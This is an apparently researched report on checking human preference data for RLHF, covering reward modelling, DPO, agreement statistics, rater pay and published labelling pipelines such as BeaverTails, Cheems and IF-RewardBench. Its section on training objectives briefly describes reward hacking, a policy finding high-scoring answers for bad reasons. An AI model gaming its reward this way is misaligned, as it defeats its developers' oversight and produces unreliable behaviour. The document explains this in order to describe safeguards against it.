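# Tiered Quality Control for RLHF Data: Novice Raters with Expert Final Review

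## Preference data and the division of work between novices and experts

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on people's judgements of which answer to a prompt is better. Gehrmann (2025), in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, traces it to 2017 work on games and robotics by Christiano and colleagues, which Stiennon and colleagues extended to text summarisation in 2020. Chatbot developers have used it widely since.

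RLHF requires a great many judgements, and some of them are hard. Almost anyone can tell which of two birthday poems rhymes, but few people can tell which of two answers about a drug interaction is safe. Tiered quality control divides this work into stages, or tiers, each with its own level of skill and authority. Novice raters, who lack specialist knowledge of the subject or long training in the task, make small judgements first. Software and further raters check them, and an expert reviewer decides the cases that still look doubtful.

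### From a comparison to a trained policy

Each unit of work is a preference pair, which consists of one prompt, two model answers and a label that marks the better one. On Outlier, a data-work platform owned by the US company Scale AI, raters read a conversation, assess two models' answers to the same prompt, choose the better one and justify the choice, according to the instructions quoted in La Nación's *Cómo es trabajar de entrenar y evaluar a una IA*. A Spanish mathematician who works there told the newspaper that raters apply the project's own criteria first (instruction following, accuracy, and appropriate register and formatting) and choose the overall winner last.

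The usual reason for asking people to compare answers rather than write them is that telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than producing a good one, as Lambert explains in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Raters often mark their preference on a five-point scale with a tie in the middle, or on an eight-point scale that forces a choice. Developers commonly reduce the mark to "A" or "B" before training, so a slight preference counts as much as a strong one. The preferred answer doesn't have to be correct. If both answers get a date wrong, the rater picks the less bad one, and the pair can still be useful.

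Developers also want both answers to come from the current model or a closely related one, because models write differently. Pairs therefore become less useful as models change, and teams have to collect new ones. Any checking has to fit the delivery schedule. In a smaller contract that Lambert describes, worth about $500,000, data arrives weekly for six weeks, and the buyer expects to discard more of the early batches than of the later ones.

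People cannot judge every answer that a model writes during training, so developers fit a reward model: a second model that takes a prompt and an answer and returns one number, the reward r. The usual link between rewards and labels is a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

P(A better than B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If A has a reward of 1.5 and B has a reward of 0.5, the gap is 1 and A has a 73% chance of being preferred. If the rewards are equal, the chance is 50%.

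Fitting infers rewards from labels. For each pair, the training program computes a loss, −ln σ(r_chosen − r_rejected), and adjusts the reward model to lower it. In the example, the loss is 0.31 if the rater chose A and 1.31 if the rater chose B. The gradient with respect to the reward gap is about 2.7 times as large in magnitude for a vote for B as for a vote for A, whether or not the rater was right.

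Only the gap between the two rewards matters, so adding 10 to both changes nothing. The gap is larger when the votes are more lopsided. If 73 of 100 raters choose A, the best-fitting gap is ln(73/27), or about 1. If 95 choose A, it is ln(95/5), or about 2.9. Real datasets have one or a few labels per pair, and the model pools the evidence from similar pairs, but greater agreement among raters still produces a larger gap. A mistake shared by 95 raters therefore produces a larger error in the reward than one shared by 73.

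The policy, the language model that developers want to improve, then writes answers to fresh prompts. The reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. The usual goal is to maximise

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where E is the average over prompts and answers, x is the prompt, y the answer, π the policy and π_ref the same model before this stage of training. The KL term measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from where they started, and β sets the price of moving. Developers charge that price because the reward model is only an estimate. A policy that is free to wander tends to find answers that score well for bad reasons, which researchers call reward hacking.

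In 2023 Rafailov and colleagues showed that developers can do without the separate reward model. Their method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), starts from a fact about the goal above: the policy that maximises it gives each answer a probability proportional to π_ref(y|x) · e^(r(x, y)/β). Solving for the reward gives β ln[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] plus a term that depends only on the prompt. When two answers to the same prompt compete, that term cancels, and the Bradley-Terry formula becomes

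P(A better than B) = σ( β ln[π(A) / π_ref(A)] − β ln[π(B) / π_ref(B)] )

Everything on the right-hand side comes from the policy and its earlier version, so the training program can fit the policy directly to the labels. With β at 0.1, a policy that has doubled A's probability and halved B's gives A a 53% chance of winning, and training would raise that chance further if the raters chose A. Both methods use the same labels, including any mistakes in them. With DPO, though, developers have no separate reward model to test before the policy changes.

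### What "expert" means

Whether someone is a novice depends on the item they are rating. Nearly all of the 35 European Outlier workers in a study covered by La Nación hold a degree, but a mathematics graduate who is an expert on a proof is still a novice on a will. "Expert" is an even looser term, because writers on data quality apply it to people who have authority for quite different reasons.

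Infobae's *Las plataformas que entrenan IA contratan a médicos y abogados* (2026) describes how cardiologists on these platforms design complicated heart cases, check reports written by an AI model and rank its answers. A domain specialist like this will spot a wrong dose but may barely know the project's labelling rules.

A senior in-house reviewer is an employee or long-serving contractor who knows the guidelines and whom a data vendor or AI laboratory trusts to decide what they mean in difficult cases. This reviewer may know no more medicine than the raters do.

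The research team decides what the labels are for. If its members hold that a short, honest refusal beats a long, evasive answer, they are setting a target that can't be checked against an outside answer. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) documents a team that set its own standard. For an audit of how language technology papers report human labelling, 12 researchers, from master's students to professors, described 72 labelling tasks. At least two of them worked on each paper independently and then discussed their differences, and a third decided what they could not settle. The team defined the resulting labels as the gold standard. They cost about €6,300 in staff time, or nearly €90 per task.

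Final review can go wrong when a project confuses these kinds of authority. For example, a cardiologist has no special standing to overrule a novice on tone, and a research team has even less standing to overrule the cardiologist on a dose.

### One item on its way through the tiers

Suppose a user asks which painkiller is safe to take with the blood thinner warfarin. Answer A is long and well laid out, but it recommends ibuprofen, which raises the risk of bleeding. Answer B is three sentences long and suggests taking paracetamol and calling the pharmacist.

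The project first separates out some scoped tasks, which are small judgements with a stated criterion, such as whether the answer names a painkiller, whether it mentions the warfarin, and whether a layperson would understand it. Three novices make these judgements independently, and each also picks an overall winner. Software compares their labels, flags anyone who finished too fast to have read the text, and scores each rater on gold items, which look ordinary but have answers the project has already settled. Two novices prefer A and one prefers B. The split triggers escalation to a higher tier, here a pharmacist, who picks B. The pharmacist's label is final, and the two raters who chose A receive it with a reason. If others keep making the same mistake, the staff rewrite the instructions.

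If all three novices had chosen A, which is quite likely given its length and polish, the split rule would have let the label through. The pharmacist would have seen the pair only if the project sent every question about medicines to expert review, or if the pair was included in a random check of the finished batch. When the reviewer accepts or rejects the whole batch based on such a check, the procedure is called acceptance sampling.

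### Agreement and correctness

Split votes cost almost nothing to detect, so projects count them. Raw agreement is the share of items on which two raters give the same label. Say that two raters have each labelled the same 100 pairs:

| | Rater 2 chose A | Rater 2 chose B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 chose A | 45 | 15 | 60 |
| Rater 1 chose B | 5 | 35 | 40 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

The two raters agree on 45 + 35 = 80 of the 100 pairs, so raw agreement is 80%. Some of that agreement is due to chance, since two people labelling by coin toss would agree on about half the pairs. Cohen's kappa corrects for this: κ = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e), where P_o is the raw agreement and P_e is the agreement expected if each rater labelled at random but kept to their own rates of A and B. Here P_e is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.5, so κ is 0.3 / 0.5 = 0.60.

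Krippendorff's alpha is calculated from disagreement, as α = 1 − D_o / D_e. The observed disagreement D_o is 0.20. The expected disagreement D_e is the probability that two labels drawn from the pooled 200 (110 As and 90 Bs) differ, which is 2 × 110 × 90 / (200 × 199), or 0.497. That makes α 0.598. James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, treats kappa and alpha as equivalent for two raters with no missing labels, but they are only close, because kappa keeps each rater's own rates and alpha pools them. Alpha has the practical advantage of working with any number of raters and with missing labels, which are normal when each novice sees only part of a batch.

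Agreement statistics are harder to interpret when one label is much more common than the other. On a scoped task such as "does the answer contain a dangerous instruction?", two raters might both answer no on 90 of 100 items and disagree on the other 10, with each rater answering yes on 5. Raw agreement is 90%, but kappa is −0.05, slightly worse than chance, because the raters never agreed that an answer was dangerous. Gwet's AC1, which some researchers report alongside kappa for skewed data, is 0.89 on the same labels. A project that reports only one coefficient can therefore make agreement on this task look strong or very poor, depending on which one it chooses.

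Measures of agreement between raters do not compare labels with the truth. Two raters who are each right 90% of the time and err independently agree on 82% of two-way choices. Two raters who follow the same faulty rule and make no other mistakes agree on 100%. If that rule fails on one choice in ten, they are only as accurate as the first two, despite their higher agreement.

Gehrmann found a real case with AI models as the raters. The task was to judge whether an article supported a summary of it. Two reasoning models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, agreed with each other on 89% of the items, while the dataset's human raters had agreed with one another on 73%. Yet the models Gehrmann tested matched the human labels on only about 70 to 74% of items. Since there were only two possible labels, these figures imply that the two models gave the same answer, against the human label, on a fifth to a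 quarter of the items. Gehrmann infers that they look for similar features in the text. The human label may well be wrong on some of those items, given how often the humans disagreed, but the 89% agreement doesn't help identify which ones.

Low agreement is also ambiguous. In the audit by Kunilovskaya and colleagues, alpha between the human labellers was only 0.585, although all of them were researchers who had piloted the task together. Some questions need more judgement than their wording suggests, and people may differ on matters of taste.

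### Who does the work in 2026

Paid work has shifted towards people with credentials. Mercor, a San Francisco company that hires professionals to train AI models, said in January that it was paying about $2 million a day, according to Fortune (2026). By August its figure was more than $4 million a day, with 30,000 contractors, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026). On Prolific, a British data-work platform, experts now make up 30% of participants, and recruiters offer civil rights attorneys up to $400 an hour, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models*, a summary of Bloomberg's reporting.

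The gap in pay between novices and experts is wide. Infobae reports figures from Yale researcher Julián Posada showing that Outlier advertises maximum hourly rates of $180 for physicians in the United States, $12.50 for work in Swahili in Tanzania and $7.50 for work in Tagalog in the Philippines. Much of that difference comes from the country rather than the skill. *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI*, in Dagens PS, compares pay by type of task and gives $12 to $25 an hour for simple tasks and $75 to $200 for licensed professionals. Mercor compiled those numbers from job sites and has an interest in how they look, but they give the order of magnitude.

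Tiered review can cost less than having a specialist review everything, but the saving depends on how hard the pairs are. If a specialist paid $150 an hour needs ten minutes per pair, reviewing 1,000 pairs costs $25,000. If three novices paid $20 an hour each spend five minutes on every pair, and 15% of the pairs go to the specialist, the total is $8,750, of which $5,000 pays the novices and $3,750 the specialist. If the pairs are hard enough that the novices also need ten minutes and half the pairs go to the specialist, the total is $22,500, a saving of only $2,500.

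The market seems to be moving towards that harder mix. Báo Mới's *Lo ngại làn sóng bác sĩ, luật sư tham gia huấn luyện* follows Brook Hansen, an American data worker who ten years ago transcribed audio and drew boxes around cars. In the 2020s she moved on to checking documents for accuracy and comparing chatbot answers, sometimes for hours at a stretch, and she now spends much of her time looking for the next job. Machines have taken over much of the simplest labelling. 양's report for a Korean daily, *AI ‘눈’ 붙이던 노동자들… AI에 쫓겨난다*, describes an image-labelling workshop in Tongren, in south-west China, where staff fell from 50 to 20 and yearly pay from 54,000 yuan to about 21,600. Nobody has published matching figures for preference pairs. Lambert writes that the balance of human and AI labels behind the latest models is unknown, and that many new teams skip human data altogether. Developers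 can produce labels without a rater when a program can check the answer, as with a sum or a poem whose every sentence must start with g.

Specialists' work is also divided into parts. On one Mercor project for social workers, a team of 40 writes tasks from invented case files, a second team reviews the model's answers, and a third adds information, according to El Cronista's *La última jugada del megamillonario más “escuchado” por Milei*. High pay does not guarantee careful labels either. A communications expert told Bianet, a Turkish news site, that her client sharply cut the time for each task, withheld pay for work that ran over, and tripled the workforce, while team leads rarely answered questions about changing guidelines. A reviewer in that position has the credentials required for the top tier but little time to do the work.

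Novices are suited to judgements that an ordinary reader is qualified to make, such as whether an explanation is clear or a reply is rude, and to narrow checks that need more patience than knowledge, such as whether a cited page contains the quoted sentence. Software and AI models will compete with novices for these checks first. Any plan that relies on cheap novice labels has to allow for this, because novices are likely to be slow and to disagree on the pairs that machines have not already settled.

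## Documented pipelines, from first label to acceptance

Most public knowledge of tiered checking comes from teams that release their datasets and describe how they made them. Their pipelines differ mainly in what happens when a checker disagrees with a label. The checker can correct the label, send back the whole batch, pass the item to someone more senior, or delete the item. Correcting labels takes expert time, and deleting items usually loses the difficult examples.

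### From full review to batch rejection

The most expensive approach is for experts to read everything. *DuReader* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2017) describes how the Chinese search company Baidu did this for 200,000 search questions. About 800 workers read search results and wrote answers in their own words, which needed the same kind of checking as preference data. Baidu hired workers who passed an exam, with a required accuracy above 95%. Then 52 experts reviewed every answer and corrected the wrong ones. They judged only about 90% of the answers right, which implies some 42,000 corrections among 420,000 answers.

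After the experts' review, Baidu divided the data into 20 groups by who had worked on it, and other experts rechecked 5% of each group. If fewer than 95% of the sampled answers were right, the workers and experts responsible had to revise the answers, and this repeated until overall accuracy reached 95%. Having experts read every answer therefore nominally guaranteed an improvement from about 90% to 95%, though the true figure may have been higher. The whole project took 51,408 hours, or about 15 minutes per question.

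Experts also reviewed every label in the much easier task of deciding whether a search query was a question. Workers got more than 98% of these right. The experts therefore read about 280,000 labels to correct fewer than 5,600, and they could have learned from a modest sample that the workers needed little supervision.

Six years later, Ji, Liu and colleagues (2023) relied much more on sampling in *BEAVERTAILS*. Their team at Peking University wanted raters to rank a language model's answers to provocative questions separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. The vendor, AIJet Data, started with about 200 candidates and kept the 70 who matched at least 90% of the researchers' answers on a test. Its quality team reviewed every pair in a finished batch. The researchers then sampled at least 10% of the batch and accepted it if they agreed with at least 90% of the sampled labels, though a 10%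 sample is weak evidence about a small batch. Two researchers had to inspect a batch before the team could reject it. The team did not insist on full agreement because no vendor could deliver it profitably and it might have imposed the researchers' own biases on the data.

For the first two weeks the researchers rejected every batch, and AIJet urgently asked for meetings. The problem was more with the task than with the raters. Raters had to judge whether a question and its answer were safe and then rank the answers, all in a single task. The two teams also disagreed about what makes an answer to a harmful question harmless, including whether a factual mistake counts as harm and how a model should discuss gun control. Much of the early ranking data was useless, because a ranking by harmlessness means little when the safety labels it depends on are wrong.

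The researchers then split the work into two stages. Raters first checked each answer against 14 kinds of harm, such as privacy violation or self-harm, and ranked the answers afterwards. Agreement in quality tests rose by about 15%, partly because yes-or-no questions made the researchers' intentions clearer. Raters who thought a first-stage label was wrong could flag it for the research team to correct. Over two months, agreement between raters and researchers rose from 60–70% to 88–92%. Some batches presumably still failed near the end, since part of that final range is below the 90% threshold.

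The published rankings are less certain than those figures suggest. In the larger release, raters agreed on 82% of safety labels but only 62% of helpfulness and 61% of harmlessness preferences. Agreement of 82% matches the earlier example of two independent raters who are each right 90% of the time, while 62% corresponds to raters who are each right only about 75% of the time (0.75² + 0.25² ≈ 0.62).

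The 90% acceptance rule is therefore hard to reconcile with the preferences, although raters may also disagree about helpfulness without either being wrong. A likely explanation is that reviewers tend to accept a defensible choice, even if a second rater starting from scratch would have chosen differently. Ji and colleagues used these less settled rankings to train the two models behind their Safe RLHF method, a reward model for helpfulness and a cost model for harm.

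Batch rejection is still in use. For *MultiWorldBench* (2026), a benchmark of AI-generated video, inspectors check 20% of each batch. If more than 10% of the inspected labels are wrong, a different annotator relabels the entire batch independently. A new annotator is less likely to repeat the first one's misunderstanding of the instructions, but the project pays to label the batch twice.

### Escalation through several teams

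*CHEEMS* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2025) describes a pipeline that escalates individual items instead of rejecting whole batches. Rejecting a batch works badly when only a few of its items are in dispute. The pipeline produced Chinese preference data for a project by the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Xiaohongshu, a social media company. Its 29 full-time annotators all have bachelor's degrees, and a system assigns them prompts that suit their knowledge and past performance.

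Two annotators label each prompt independently and must reach 90% agreement. Where they differ, they discuss the case and try to settle it using the written guidelines rather than personal taste. If they can't, the case goes to the data delivery team, then the data operations team, and finally the algorithm developers.

The delivery team checks 30% of the labels that pass this stage, the operations team also checks 30%, independently, and the research team validates the final results. If the first two teams sample at random from the same pool, 49% of labels are checked by neither (0.7 × 0.7). If the operations team skips items the delivery team has already checked, the figure is 40%. Later teams can reject labels that earlier teams approved, so teams gain little by approving work carelessly.

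Cheems uses single-blind review, which seems to mean that reviewers see the labels they are checking. The project chose this because it has few reviewers and wanted them to cover as much data as possible. Many projects test their raters with gold items, but Cheems also tests its reviewers by mixing gold items into the review queue.

Annotators complete about 40 comparisons a day, of three answers each, or one every 12 minutes in an eight-hour day. The benchmark part of Cheems has 2,492 prompts with five comparisons each. If two people do every comparison, the first labels alone take about 620 person-days, or roughly a month for the full team.

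#### Merging contradictory rankings

The five comparisons overlap, so annotators can contradict one another without doing the same task. Suppose one annotator ranks answers A, B and C in the order C, A, B, and another ranks B, C and D in the order B, C, D. Together, they place C above A, A above B, and B above C, which is a cycle.

The Cheems team resolves cycles with a graph in which each answer is a point and each preference is an arrow. An algorithm finds cycles and merges all the answers in each one into a single point, repeating until none remain. In the example, A, B and C become tied above D. Merging doesn't determine which annotator was right, and it also erases the judgement that A beats B, which nobody had directly disputed.

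Five answers to a prompt make ten possible pairs. The finished benchmark has about seven usable pairs per prompt, so ties, whether original or created by merging, removed roughly three in ten.

Wen and colleagues also measured how often the original labels conflicted with the merged rankings. Human labels conflicted 20% of the time on prompts from public datasets and 22% on instructions from real users. Labels from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024, conflicted 26% and 32% of the time. The comparison may slightly favor the humans, because a person who ranks three answers together can't create a cycle among them, whereas GPT-4o judged answers two at a time in the project's training data and may have done so here as well. Even so, a human conflict rate of about one in five is high for a project that requires 90% agreement. The agreement rule covers two people doing the same work, and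 many of the conflicts probably came from different people doing overlapping work.

The team also used the human labels to filter machine labels. They trained a reward model on 37,618 human comparisons and used it to screen a much larger set from GPT-4o. Reward models trained on the unfiltered GPT-4o labels picked the better answer for 78% of the benchmark's public prompts. Filtering raised this to 84%, and training on the human labels alone gave 85%. Annotators had labelled the benchmark under the same protocol as the human training data, which gives that data an advantage on this benchmark. On RewardBench, an English benchmark, the filtered machine labels gave 91% and the human labels 90%.

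#### Looser chains

In *MM-RLHF*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) built a dataset on images, video and safety with more than 50 annotators and eight experts in multimodal research, the study of AI models that handle pictures as well as text. Annotators scored each answer for helpfulness, faithfulness to the image and ethics, ranked the answers, and wrote down their reasons. The experts checked the work periodically instead of reviewing a fixed share, and discussed it with the annotators. Weak samples went back for relabelling.

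The team also had a rule for ties, which other projects tend to discard. Annotators wrote a correct answer when every answer was poor, and put deliberate mistakes into one answer when several were equally good. This produces a clear winner, but the mistakes people invent may not resemble those that models make.

The project produced 120,000 pairs from about 30,000 questions in two months. Long questions about images took more than eight minutes each on average, so the 9,575 of them needed almost 1,300 hours before any review. To read everything, each of the eight experts would have had to review nearly 90 questions every working day. They can't have given most of them more than a glance, and the quality of the set depends heavily on which samples they chose to check.

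*OSReward* (2026), a benchmark for reward models that judge AI agents operating a computer, used experts to settle disagreements between raters. Six computer science graduate students first tried out the applications. Three of them then watched each recording of an agent at work and independently decided whether it had succeeded, giving a written reason for each verdict. When they disagreed, three experienced researchers in the field reviewed the recording and the reasons. Writing reasons discourages snap judgements and helps the researchers see what the disagreement is about. Labelling, expert review and a second check of the hardest cases took about 800 hours. As in the warfarin example, a mistake that all three raters share does not trigger escalation, so only the second check could catch it.

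### Discarding disputed pairs

Two benchmarks from 2026 avoid some of this work by leaving out pairs on which people or machines disagree. *IF-RewardBench* (Wen, Niu and colleagues, 2026) tests how well AI judges can tell whether an answer follows its instructions. The team recruited 22 college students, who had to pass an exam and complete a tutorial. For each answer, two students independently decided whether it met each requirement in the prompt, such as a particular format or style. An inspector made spot checks, relabelled any disagreements and discussed them with the students until they reached a consensus. Cohen's kappa for the students' initial labels was 0.67.

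The team derived preferences from the separate judgements, without anyone picking an overall winner. One answer beat another only if it met every requirement that the other met and at least one more. Two people then checked each pair, and the team kept it only if both thought the preference was correct. The team kept 9,145 pairs (71.2%) and discarded about 3,700.

Kappa rose to 0.87 in this last round, but confirming an existing label is easier than producing one, so the increase doesn't mean that the students had become better judges. The verifiers were also told to remove ambiguous cases, including pairs in which both answers broke the same rule but the loser broke it less badly, and pairs in which the loser was better written. Removing these makes sense for a benchmark, because good judges lose points when the answer key is doubtful. It is a worse policy for training data, because users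 run into such trade-offs constantly and a reward model trained only on clear-cut pairs can't score them reliably.

*LegalRewardBench* (2026) uses specialists at the start. Annotators with legal training write the criteria that a sound answer must satisfy. Fixed rules then score the answers when a task has a checkable result, such as predicting a sentence, and an AI model scores the rest against the criteria. The preferred answer must outscore the other by at least 10%, which removes close calls. An annotator then checks every pair against the same criteria, and the team drops any pair where the annotator disagrees with the automatic preference. This saves specialist time because one set of criteria can serve many answers to the same question. But if the specialists leave something out, the scoring model and the annotator are unlikely to catch the omission, since both rely on the same criteria.

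### Checking effort when there is no right answer

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) presents Community Alignment, a dataset that records how preferences differ among people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. The researchers therefore could not treat labels as potentially wrong, as all the pipelines above do. They told raters to follow their own opinion and to ignore what the company might want. A reviewer who overruled a rater's choice would have destroyed the information the project was meant to collect.

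The team at Meta therefore checked whether raters were paying attention. Every rater first completed ten training tasks, each with several rounds of conversation. In this phase, 9.4% of the tasks were attention tests, in which only one answer was relevant to the prompt. For instance, a request for a school science essay might come with one essay, a recipe, a joke and advice on booking a cruise. Anyone who failed two of these tests had to leave.

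Raters also explained each choice in writing. Meta's auditors and the vendor's managers graded the explanations in a random sample of more than 1,000 conversations as high, medium or low quality. Raters worked in queues of 500 people who shared a country and language. Before starting real work, each queue as a whole had to pass at least 85% of its attention tests, and auditors had to grade at least 85% of its explanations as medium or high.

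During production, raters explained 28% of their choices. The team removed people who repeatedly gave poor explanations, pasted in old ones or appeared to use AI to write them. It removed more than 350 raters in total, while 3,603 contributed to the finished dataset of 233,319 comparisons.

Meta wanted explanations in English so that the vendor could audit them in every country, which excluded people who speak only Hindi or Portuguese. The explanations are also imperfect evidence of effort, because a careful rater may write badly and a careless one may write a plausible sentence about an answer chosen at random.

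### Who has the last word

These projects use the word "expert" loosely. The summary of BeaverTails describes its rankings as "expert comparison data", although the raters were college-educated contractors who had passed an English test. *IF-RewardBench* describes its annotators as "human experts", but they were college students. The lack of specialists matters less for this benchmark, because the team had already removed prompts that required highly specialised knowledge.

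Senior staff or researchers have the final say in BeaverTails and Cheems. The same is broadly true of MM-RLHF, whose eight experts know multimodal AI but have no special expertise in the medical images among its topics. DuReader's 52 experts probably belong in this group too, since they could hardly have been specialists in all of its questions, which range from wisdom teeth to the colours of academic gowns.

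Subject experts review last in both *OSReward*, which covers computer-using agents, and *Perception or Prejudice* (2026), a dataset of videos for testing how AI models judge personality. In the latter, 24 trained annotators checked and corrected behavioural clues that an AI model had drafted, and reviewers with training in psychology settled the borderline cases. The team treated abnormally high acceptance rates as a warning sign and filtered out the affected work, about 8% of submitted videos. The remaining core annotators corrected or deleted 23% of the clues. When two annotators checked the same video, their verdicts agreed 77% of the time.

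The clearest case of subject experts controlling preference data is a project with no novices. *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (Sencar, Beka and colleagues, 2026) describes how seven scholars of Islamic thought, ethics and related fields formed three teams, each under a senior scholar who reviewed and validated the work. In about a year they produced 5,400 preference pairs and 2,800 model answers for direct imitation, or around 23 items per person per week. Many items required the scholars to write or heavily revise an answer, so the pace isn't directly comparable with MM-RLHF's 120,000 pairs in two months, but it gives a sense of how much specialist time a project needs when novices can't do part of the work.

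None of these preference datasets combines novice labels with final review by subject specialists, so some of the evidence for that arrangement has to come from related kinds of data.

| Pipeline | First labels | Checks | Disputed or rejected labels | Reported figures | Last word |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DuReader, He and colleagues | About 800 workers | 52 experts review all; other experts recheck 5% | Experts correct answers; groups below 95% need revision | Workers about 90% right | Experts, probably generalists |
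| BeaverTails, Ji and colleagues | 70 raters | Vendor reviews all; researchers sample at least 10% | Researchers reject batches below 90% agreement | Agreement up from 60–70% to 88–92% | Research team |
| Cheems, Wen and colleagues | 29 annotators, two per prompt | One team checks 30%, another team 30%, then researchers | Discussion, then three higher teams; software merges cycles | Conflict rate 20–22% | Developers and researchers |
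| MM-RLHF, Zhang and colleagues | More than 50 annotators | Eight experts make periodic checks | Annotators redo weak samples | 120,000 pairs in two months | AI researchers |
| Community Alignment, Zhang and colleagues | 3,603 raters | Attention tests and audits of written reasons | Team removes careless raters | More than 350 removed | Each rater, on their own preference |
| IF-RewardBench, Wen and colleagues | 22 students, two per answer | Inspector makes spot checks; two people verify each pair | Inspector relabels; team drops disputed pairs | Kappa 0.67, then 0.87; 71.2% of pairs kept | Two verifiers who must agree |
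| *LegalRewardBench* | Rules or an AI model, using specialists' criteria | An annotator verifies every pair | Team drops mismatches | Score gap of at least 10% | Annotator |
| *MultiWorldBench* | Annotators with 30 practice items | Inspectors check 20% of each batch | A different annotator relabels the batch | At most 10% errors allowed | Inspectors |
| *OSReward* | Six graduate students, three per recording | Researchers see disagreements and recheck hard cases | Researchers decide | About 800 hours | Subject experts |
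| *Perception or Prejudice* | 24 annotators correcting AI drafts | Two annotators on some videos; expert panel | Panel settles borderline cases | 77% agreement | Subject experts |
| Islamic ethics data, Sencar and colleagues | Seven subject experts | Senior scholars review | Scholars revise answers | 5,400 pairs in about a year | Subject experts |

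## Splitting a comparison into small, bounded tasks

To say which of two answers is better, a rater has to decide whether each one is true, does what the user asked and is clear, and then how much each criterion should count. A novice can make only some of these judgments, and a single vote doesn't show what decided it. Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026) point out in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* that even the raters may not know why they preferred one answer.

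In a scoped task, a rater judges one thing at a time. BeaverTails got better labels by separating its safety questions from its rankings, but dividing work for untrained people is an older practice than RLHF for chatbots.

### From editing to rule checks

*Soylent* (Bernstein, Little and colleagues, 2010) describes a tool that let writers pay workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace for small jobs, to shorten or proofread a text inside Microsoft Word. When workers got open-ended editing tasks, about 30% of the results were poor. Some workers did as little as possible, such as one who corrected a single spelling mistake in a paragraph full of errors. Others did too much, such as one who replaced the word "dominant" with ten synonyms in a row.

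Find-Fix-Verify divides editing into three stages. In the shortening tool, ten workers first mark passages that could be shorter, and the software keeps any passage that at least two of them marked. Five workers then rewrite each passage. Finally, five new workers, none of whom wrote the rewrites, vote to remove any that contain errors or change the meaning.

Separating the first two stages matters because people who choose which error to fix tend to choose the easiest one. It also lets the software identify which rewrites address the same problem.

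The voting stage helped only moderately. Of 126 suggested rewrites, 37 were ungrammatical. The voters removed 19 of these along with 15 good ones, which lowered the share of ungrammatical rewrites from 29% to 20%.

A proofreading test of the same system exposed two further weaknesses. Workers left four errors unfixed because each was in a passage with a more obvious mistake, so a task that asks raters to mark a faulty span should let them mark several. Workers also failed to correct "GUI" (graphical user interface) to "GUIs" because they didn't know the term. Dividing the work controlled how much effort workers made, but it couldn't make up for missing knowledge.

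Google's AI laboratory DeepMind applied a similar idea to its chatbot Sparrow in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese and colleagues, 2022). The researchers wrote 23 short rules, such as "Do not make statements which are threatening", each of which made sense without the others. A rater received one rule, tried to get Sparrow to break it, and then recorded whether it had.

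To find out whether specific rules produce better labels, the team collected 1,078 conversations with an earlier version of the chatbot. Each conversation received two independent ratings on every specific harm rule and on a single general rule that banned harmful statements. To avoid fatigue, no rater judged more than five rules per conversation. The team merged the specific labels into one verdict on whether the chatbot had broken any of those rules. Agreement between raters, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.53 for that verdict and 0.37 for the general rule. Specific rules clearly improved agreement, though 0.53 is still not high.

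The specific labels also appeared easier to learn from. The team trained one classifier to check a named rule and another to predict only whether a conversation was safe. They compared the two by AUC, the probability that a classifier gives a randomly chosen violation a higher risk score than a randomly chosen safe conversation. With all the training data, the rule-based classifier scored 0.85 and the general one 0.77. With half the data, the rule-based classifier still scored 0.81. However, the team trained the two classifiers by different methods, which may explain part of the gap.

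Raters also checked Sparrow's factual claims against excerpts from web pages. They judged separately whether an answer was plausible and whether the excerpt supported it. Novices can do this without researching the subject, but they may approve a false claim if the web page is wrong too. Glaese and colleagues found that Sparrow continued to break its rule against medical advice, possibly because search results often provided convincing support for its answers.

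Raters can also compare two answers on a single attribute. In *Omni-Reward* (Jin, Yuan and colleagues, 2025), three doctoral students in computer science wrote criteria for each prompt. For every item, each student then independently decided which answer better met a given criterion, with ties allowed. The team discarded 23% of items because the criterion was invalid and then another 15% because the students' preferences conflicted. This removed more than a third of the items, so narrowing a question does not always make it clear, even to highly educated raters.

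### A medical pair taken apart

Suppose a woman writes that her father is 74, takes lisinopril for high blood pressure and has mild kidney disease. His doctor has told him to eat less salt, and she asks whether a salt substitute would help.

Answer A recommends a salt substitute made of potassium chloride. It says that cutting down on sodium is especially useful for someone who takes lisinopril and has kidney disease, and it links to a health charity's page that says the same. Answer B advises her to ask the doctor or pharmacist before using a salt substitute, because most of them contain potassium, which can build up in someone with her father's illness and medicine. It suggests lemon and herbs instead, and links to a general page about cooking with less salt.

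Answer B is the safer one. Lisinopril and kidney disease both make it harder for the body to get rid of potassium, and too much potassium can disturb the heart's rhythm. The project could divide the comparison as follows, with each result converted to a score between 0 and 1:

| Task | Rater | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check one rule: does the answer mention the father's medicine and illness? | Novice | Yes (1) | Yes (1) |
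| Mark a faulty span: does any sentence contradict another? | Novice | No (1) | No (1) |
| Verify a claim: does the linked page support the answer's main claim? | Novice | Yes (1) | No (0) |
| Rate one attribute: how easy is the answer to follow, from 1 to 5? | Novice | 5 (1) | 4 (0.75) |
| Is the advice safe for this patient? | Clinician | No (0) | Yes (1) |

The novices have made no mistakes, but their scores favour A, the dangerous answer. A mentions lisinopril but not how it interacts with potassium, and its source supports a claim about sodium that is true but doesn't settle the question. B's warning is correct, but the page it links to doesn't mention potassium.

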